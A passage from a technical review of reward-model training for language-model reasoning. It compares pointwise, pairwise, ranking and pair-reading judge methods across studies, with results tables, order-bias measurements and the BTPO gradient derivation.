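Li and Li's PQM ranks the steps within one solution, and in their own tests it usually beat cross-entropy at best-of-N. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) tests PQM's loss again, alongside a new way to label steps. Each label measures how much a step raises a language model's probability of the right answer relative to several wrong ones. In the pen problem, "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs" should make £15 more likely relative to £18. These labels need no sampled continuations and took 84% less time to produce than Monte Carlo values.

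Lee and colleagues labelled the same 80,000 solutions both ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM with each of three losses:

| Labels | Loss | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score | MATH, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4% |
| Monte Carlo | Squared error | 31.0 | 43.1 | 45.4% |
| Monte Carlo | PQM | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0% |
| New method | Cross-entropy | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2% |
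| New method | Squared error | 35.5 | 59.9 | 47.2% |
| New method | PQM | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2% |

PQM's loss was the best of the three at locating errors on ProcessBench, leading by 6.9 points with Monte Carlo labels but only 0.1 with the new labels. On PRMBench, it came first with Monte Carlo labels and last with the new ones. It came last at best-of-8 with both sets of labels. Lee and colleagues used the cutoff that gave the highest F1 on each benchmark of step judgements, so a poorly placed zero point is unlikely to explain the differences there.

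The best-of-8 result reverses what Li and Li found, but the gaps are only 1 to 2 points, or 5 to 10 of the 500 problems. The two teams also combined step scores differently. Li and Li ranked solutions by their lowest step score, which is very sensitive to the sharp drop that PQM's loss creates at an error. Lee and colleagues used the average, which the drop affects less when many sound steps come before it.

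PQM's loss helped with step judgements when the labels were Monte Carlo values from eight continuations, but it had no advantage with labels that led to better PRMBench scores under every loss. We would expect this if ranking losses tolerate noisy values. The labels mattered more than the loss on PRMBench, where changing the labels added 11 to 20 points and changing the loss moved the score by at most 6.6.

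### Comparisons on general preference data

Two larger comparisons use chat preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning.

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model does more than a reward model needs to do. To choose between responses, a reward model only has to score them in the same order as their true rewards, a condition they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. The Bradley-Terry loss also trains the model to fit the probability of each preference, which may be harder.

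One alternative to pairwise training splits each comparison into two examples, labeling the winner 1 and the loser 0. An ordinary classifier trains on the responses one at a time, and its output before the sigmoid serves as the reward. The loss is pointwise, but the labels still come from comparisons.

For answer-key pairs, a classifier trained to label winners 1 and losers 0 has the same ideal scores as Bradley-Terry. If W(y) and L(y) are the probabilities of drawing solution y as a winner and as a loser, then y is labeled 1 with probability W(y) / (W(y) + L(y)). The log-odds are log[W(y) / L(y)], which is the ideal Bradley-Terry score with the unknown constant set to zero. Each problem also supplies equal numbers of winners and losers, so learning how hard a problem is can't lower the classifier's loss. The match is less exact for human preferences, because a response gets the same label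 whether it loses to an excellent response or a poor one.

Sun and colleagues tested both methods on two chat datasets, using another reward model in place of human annotators. Across more than 12,000 runs, they varied the language model, the way of choosing responses, the number of comparisons and the share of wrong labels. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the annotating model graded its choices. The classifiers did better overall and lost less accuracy as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

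This is evidence against a popular argument for pairwise training. He and colleagues expected training on the order of responses to tolerate noise, but here the loss that compares two responses directly tolerated it less. Taken at face value, the result would favour Bradley-Terry for pairs from a reliable answer key and a classifier for pairs from rough Monte Carlo values. However, the simulated annotators made most of their mistakes on pairs of similar quality, while an answer checker may misjudge a solution of any quality. The reward models were also small networks or decision trees that took fixed summaries of the text as input, so the finding may not hold when training changes a whole language model.

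*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators and a 70-billion-parameter model. The annotators rated two responses to a prompt for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then recorded which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Reward models could therefore be trained on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses. The comparisons added some information, since annotators still preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

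Besides the usual loss and the version with a required margin, the team tried a scaled version:

loss = −k · log σ(s(better) − s(worse))

Here k is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. Using k = 3 for a strong preference has the same effect as including it in the data three times, and doesn't force the scores apart by a fixed amount.

| Training | RewardBench overall | RewardBench reasoning |
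|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Bradley-Terry with a required margin | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Ratings first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% | 96.7% |

Overall, the best pairwise version trailed the pointwise one by only 0.3 points, and training on ratings and then on comparisons beat both. Wang and colleagues conclude that format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The datasets didn't match perfectly, because the Bradley-Terry training data excluded pairs with no clear winner.

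The plain Bradley-Terry loss was 2.1 points ahead of squared error on reasoning, but this lead may have little to do with reasoning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that correct mathematics responses in RewardBench put their answers in a box, while incorrect ones put them after the heading "Answer". An evaluator that happens to favour boxed answers therefore gains accuracy without checking any mathematics. Wang, Zeng and colleagues no longer consider RewardBench a useful test of the best reward models, which score above 95% on it.

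The two kinds of model also scored responses on very different scales. Models trained on ratings usually produced scores between 0 and 4, so a developer could discard every response below 3. The team's best Bradley-Terry model produced scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and these had no fixed meaning.

### The comparisons side by side

Pairwise and ranking losses beat pointwise losses in most tests where an evaluator chose solutions or guided a search. But many of those tests also changed the training examples or the way scores were computed. AceMath comes closest to isolating the effect of the loss for full solutions.

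| Study | Training data | Metric | Better result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath | Mathematics solutions | Best of 8 | Pairwise, by 0.5–0.9 points over cross-entropy | Gap similar to the effect of changing the starting model |
| V-STaR | Mathematics and code solutions | Best-of-N | Pairwise (DPO) | Scoring head also changed; LoRA |
| Liang and colleagues | Mathematics solutions | Best of 64 or 100 | Pairwise (DPO, SimPO) | Scoring head also changed; LoRA |
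| Generative Verifiers | Mathematics and word-list solutions | Best-of-N | Pointwise | DPO scored by token probabilities |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mathematics solutions | Best-of-N | Pairwise (DPO), by 1.4 points over balanced cross-entropy | No scoring head in either |
| PRIME | Solutions from reinforcement learning | Accuracy of the trained writer | Tie | Short experiment |
| Unleashing Implicit Rewards | Mathematics solutions | ProcessBench F1; best-of-N | Mixed between DPO and cross-entropy | No scoring head in either |
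| He and colleagues | Steps from search trees | Best of 64 | Pairwise, by 0.4–7.9 points | Different training data |
| rStar-Math | Steps from search trees | Accuracy of tree search | Pairwise, by 0.4–3.3 points | Pairs left out ambiguous steps |
| MASPRM | Messages between agents | Accuracy of tree search | Pairwise, by 0.3–9.6 points | Different selections from the same trees |
| SVPO | Steps from search trees | Accuracy of beam search | Squared error in 7 of 8 tests; both losses together did best | Evaluator shared a network with the writer |
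| PQM | Steps with Monte Carlo labels | Best of 128 | Ranking loss, by 2.0–8.0 points | Depended on a forced gap between correct and wrong steps |
| Lee and colleagues | Steps with two kinds of label | ProcessBench F1; PRMBench; best of 8 | Ranking loss on ProcessBench; pointwise on best of 8; mixed on PRMBench | Averaging step scores may handicap PQM |
| Luo and colleagues | Steps with Monte Carlo labels | Step accuracy | Pointwise with soft labels, by 5.9 points | Needs a cutoff that pairs don't set |
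| Agrawal and colleagues | Human-labelled steps | False-positive rate | Pairwise, by 5.5 points | Depends on the cutoff; started from a pointwise model |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated chat preferences | Best of 500 | Classifier overall; Bradley-Terry with under 10% label errors | Small models on fixed text summaries |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Human chat ratings and preferences | RewardBench | Pointwise, by 0.3 points over the best purely pairwise version | Unclear pairs left out; formatting clues in the test |

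## Is it better to have a model read two solutions side by side?

The word "pairwise" can describe how a model was trained or what it reads. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs, but after training it scores one solution at a time. A pairwise judge reads two solutions together and decides which is better, or whether each is correct.

Reading both solutions lets the judge check one against the other. In the pen problem, two solutions may agree until one has 5 × 3 = 15 and the other has 5 × 3 = 18, so the judge only has to check that multiplication. Comparison won't expose a mistake that both solutions contain. A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can't happen when each solution has its own score.

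Judging pairs also takes more compute. To choose among 16 solutions, a scoring model runs 16 times, once per solution. A knockout tournament needs 15 matches, since each eliminates one solution, and comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 matches. The judge reads two solutions per match, so it reads 30 in the knockout and 240 in the full comparison. Running every match in both orders doubles these numbers.

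### PairJudge RM

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in writing about two solutions and then label each one correct or incorrect. They trained it on example judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash instead of using the Bradley-Terry objective. Gemini made 2.2 million comparisons in 343,000 tournaments, and was right about both solutions in 1.3 million of the comparisons. Liu and colleagues then removed the correct comparisons that didn't follow the required format, which left 432,000.

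The knockout pairs only solutions with different final answers. If the judge accepts one and rejects the other, the accepted solution advances. If it accepts both, one advances at random, and if it rejects both, both are eliminated. The tournament stops early if all the remaining solutions have the same answer.

These are average accuracies for three solution writers and for 16, 32 and 64 candidates:

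| Selection method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| EurusRM-7B (ORM) | 66.1% | 30.0% |
| RLHFlow-8B-LLaMA-Data (PRM) | 66.3% | 28.1% |
| Pair-reading model that writes no reasoning | 62.4% | 27.8% |
| Majority voting | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| PairJudge RM | 73.0% | 33.9% |

PairJudge RM beat the best scalar reward model on average by 6.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on OlympiadBench. Majority voting is a stronger baseline because it also beat every scalar model on average on both benchmarks. PairJudge RM beat voting by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on OlympiadBench, but voting won in two of the nine OlympiadBench settings.

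The pair-reading model in the third row did worse than both scalar models, so reading two solutions together isn't enough by itself. The benefit may come from written reasoning, although this model's training data also differed.

Liu and colleagues also trained a critic that reasons about one solution at a time, with the same computational budget. It labelled 62.3% of solutions correctly, compared with 67.3% for the pairwise judge. But the two solutions in every test pair had different final answers, so the pairwise judge had evidence that at least one was wrong. That evidence wasn't available to the critic and wouldn't be available to a judge comparing two proofs.

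### The question matters more than the format

Newer experiments isolate the effect of comparison. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had language models rate their own solutions from 1 to 10, one at a time or in pairs. With the same number of calls, rating in pairs improved their choices on programming and mathematics problems by up to 10%, but each pairwise call included twice as many solutions.

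Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, also varied the question. In one version the judge simply decided which solution was better. In another, five separate prompts each covered one aspect, such as domain knowledge or edge cases, and the majority decided. Here GPT-5.2 wrote eight solutions to each competition problem and GPT-5-mini judged them:

| Selection method | AIME | HMMT |
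|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.0% | 30.1% |
| General comparison, five votes per match | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| Five aspects, one solution at a time | 78.0% | 36.6% |
| Five aspects, two solutions at a time | 82.7% | 39.8% |

Replacing the general question with five narrow ones raised the pairwise judge's scores by 13.3 and 8.6 points. Moving from single solutions to pairs raised scores by only 4.7 and 3.2 points, and the HMMT gain was within the margin of error. Judging pairs also required up to four times as much input text, because the judge read both solutions in each match twice, once in each order.

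Comparing more than two solutions at once may work better than comparing pairs. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), scoring groups of solutions together made better use of extra computation than scoring them singly or using V1's tournament. More computation reduced the random variation in the rankings, but the systematic error levelled off, since asking a judge again doesn't help if it consistently favours a wrong solution.

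### Counting wins in LLaMA-Berry

An earlier system, described in *LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), combines a judge's verdicts on many pairs by counting wins. The judge is a 2-billion-parameter model that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether one solution is better than another. Zhang and colleagues trained it with DPO on 7.8 million examples. DPO raised the probability of the correct "Yes" or "No", not the probability of the better solution's text, so the judge isn't an implicit reward model.

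Zhang and colleagues rank solutions with a Borda count, which orders them by how many other solutions each one beats. Before counting, they add indirect wins, so if A beats B and B beats C, A also gets a win over C. They convert the rank to a score between 0 and 1, which helps guide a tree search that repeatedly criticises and rewrites full solutions.

Counting indirect wins can let one wrong verdict badly distort the ranking. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets every match right except that it prefers D to A. A simple count gives two wins each to A and B and one each to C and D. With indirect wins, the wrong verdict creates a cycle in which every solution beats every other, so all four tie. The method then breaks ties using the judge's probabilities in direct matches, where D still beats A.

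With 16 rollouts, replacing the language model's self-evaluation with this judge raised the share of problems solved on GSM8K from 81.4% to 96.1%, and the number solved on AIME 2024 from two to eight out of 30. These figures may overstate how well the judge selects, because a problem seems to count as solved if any solution in the tree is right. The system's 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, is also suspiciously high for an 8-billion-parameter model that gets 30.4% by itself, and 16 random guesses would include the right option 99% of the time.

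### Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts

A less brittle approach is to compare the solutions in pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry score directly to each one's wins and losses, without using a network to compute the score from the text.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use this method to train software agents. When all eight attempts to fix a bug fail the tests, they all get a reward of zero and the agent learns nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore have the same language model compare its failed attempts, with a correct fix for reference. For each pair it picks the attempt that made more progress and rates the preference as slight (1), clear (2) or strong (3). With this rating as the weight α, the scores minimise

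loss = −Σ α · log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) + (λ/2) · Σ s²

This is the scaled loss from *HelpSteer2-Preference* plus a ridge penalty, which keeps the scores finite when one attempt wins every match.

The model compares every pair when there are at most four attempts. With n ≥ 5 attempts, it runs a Swiss-style tournament that pairs attempts with similar records and tries to avoid rematches. The number of rounds is the smaller of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2 and n − 1. Eight attempts take five rounds of four comparisons, for a total of 20 instead of the 28 needed to cover every pair.

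Suppose attempt A beats B strongly, B beats C clearly, and C beats A slightly. These preferences form a cycle, so LLaMA-Berry's count would give a three-way tie. Without the penalty term, the best Bradley-Terry scores are 0.80 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.60 for C. The corresponding probabilities are 0.73 that A beats B, 0.60 that B beats C, and 0.80 that A beats C. The fit ranks A above C despite the slight preference for C. If all three preferences were equally strong, every score would be zero.

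Wu and colleagues convert the scores into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15 for failed attempts, so a passing attempt, which gets a reward of 1, always ranks higher. This raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 32.1% to 34.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 34.4% to 35.5%. Random rewards in the same range gave no improvement. Training took about 20% longer. Wu and colleagues don't compare the fitted scores with a simple win count, so the contribution of the Bradley-Terry step is unknown.

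The same fit can choose a solution at test time by running the matches and keeping the solution with the highest score. V1 instead ranks solutions by a weighted win rate, but it uses the Bradley-Terry model to decide which matches to run. The information a match gives about the margin m, the difference between two scores, is proportional to σ(m) · (1 − σ(m)). This is 0.25 for equal solutions and 0.018 for a margin of 4, so V1 mostly matches solutions with similar results so far. The calculation assumes that verdicts depend only on quality, which is least true of close matches.

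### Order bias and cyclic verdicts

A model that judges two solutions side by side can change its verdict when their order is swapped. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this order bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured the bias in six language models judging school texts and student essays. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in quality but only 66% of the closest pairs.

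The direction of the bias varies with the texts being compared. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict depended on the order, it chose whichever text came first 97% of the time on the school texts and 3% on the essays. Guan and Du saw a similar reversal in mathematics, where GPT-5-mini chose the first solution in 35% of comparisons between GPT-5.2's HMMT solutions but 68% of those between Qwen3-8B's. A single correction for position therefore wouldn't work across datasets.

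Guan and Du show the model each pair of solutions in both orders and pick at random if the verdicts disagree. Wu and colleagues randomise the order instead, which takes no extra computation but leaves more noise in each result. Some training methods reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders.

Cyclic verdicts are less common. For each of Guan and Du's aspect prompts, 89–98% of triples of solutions had a consistent order. Random verdicts would give 75%, since only two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons form a cycle. Brocai and Becker found no full cycles when they counted order-dependent verdicts as ties. More often, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

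Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem for a knockout than cycles. On GPT-5.2's HMMT solutions, the majority vote across Guan and Du's aspect prompts favored the correct solution in 83% of matches against an incorrect one. If only one of eight solutions is correct, it must win three matches, which at that rate happens 0.83³ = 57% of the time. The odds improve when several solutions are correct, but redrawing the bracket five times still gave HMMT accuracies ranging from 36.6% to 40.9%, and the lowest is the same as the accuracy from checking solutions one at a time.

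### Reasoning first, then scoring one solution

A model that scores solutions separately avoids order bias and cycles, and it can still write out its reasoning first, as one version of GenRM does. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, train such a model from preference pairs. The method, BTPO, has the model write some reasoning o about a solution y and then uses the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution is good. The average of this probability over all the reasoning the model might write is the solution's Bradley-Terry strength:

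p(y) = E[P(Yes | y, o)]

The preference data contain no reasoning, so training has to treat it as a hidden variable. This changes the gradient. An ordinary reward model computes its score directly from the solution, but here a change in the network's weights affects both the verdict that follows a piece of reasoning and the chance of writing that reasoning at all. Feng and colleagues estimate both effects from four samples per solution:

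∇ log p(y) ≈ Σᵢ ωᵢ · [∇ log P(Yes | y, oᵢ) + ∇ log π(oᵢ | y)]

Here π(oᵢ | y) is the probability of writing reasoning oᵢ, and ωᵢ is that sample's share of the total "Yes" probability. The gradient for the pair is then

∇ loss = −[p(l) / (p(w) + p(l))] · [∇ log p(w) − ∇ log p(l)]

The first factor is the probability of the wrong order, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient. Suppose two samples for the better solution give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The solution's strength is their average, 0.6, and their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so training reinforces the first sample's reasoning three times as strongly as the second's. If the worse solution's strength is 0.2, the first factor is 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25, and the update is small because the order is already mostly right.

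Earlier methods used standard reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the human preference and 0 otherwise, but a judge choosing between two options can easily be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that the critiques were flawed in roughly 20–30% of correct verdicts, and in 44% for one model. Feng and colleagues criticize these methods for leaving out the factor that gives badly ranked pairs more weight in training.

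They tested its importance with Llama-3.2-3B, measuring accuracy on held-out pairs:

| Training method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no reasoning | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, reasoning written in advance | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| BTPO without the weighting factor | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

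Adding reasoning from the untrained model helped little, but training the reasoning added another 3.5 points in mathematics. Removing the factor severely hurt performance in mathematics, probably because training then keeps widening the score gap in pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Earlier methods may have failed for a different reason, since those based on GRPO already ignore a pair once every sampled verdict on it is right and all the rewards are equal.

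The pair-reading judges in this study did badly. With Qwen2.5-7B, a judge trained by GRPO ranked 53.7% of mathematics pairs correctly, barely better than guessing, while BTPO reached 85.4%. Feng and colleagues suggest that pretraining rarely includes paired responses and that evaluating two responses at once is harder for language models. But PairJudge RM started from the same Qwen model and worked well after fine-tuning on 432,000 example judgements, which the GRPO-trained judge did not have.
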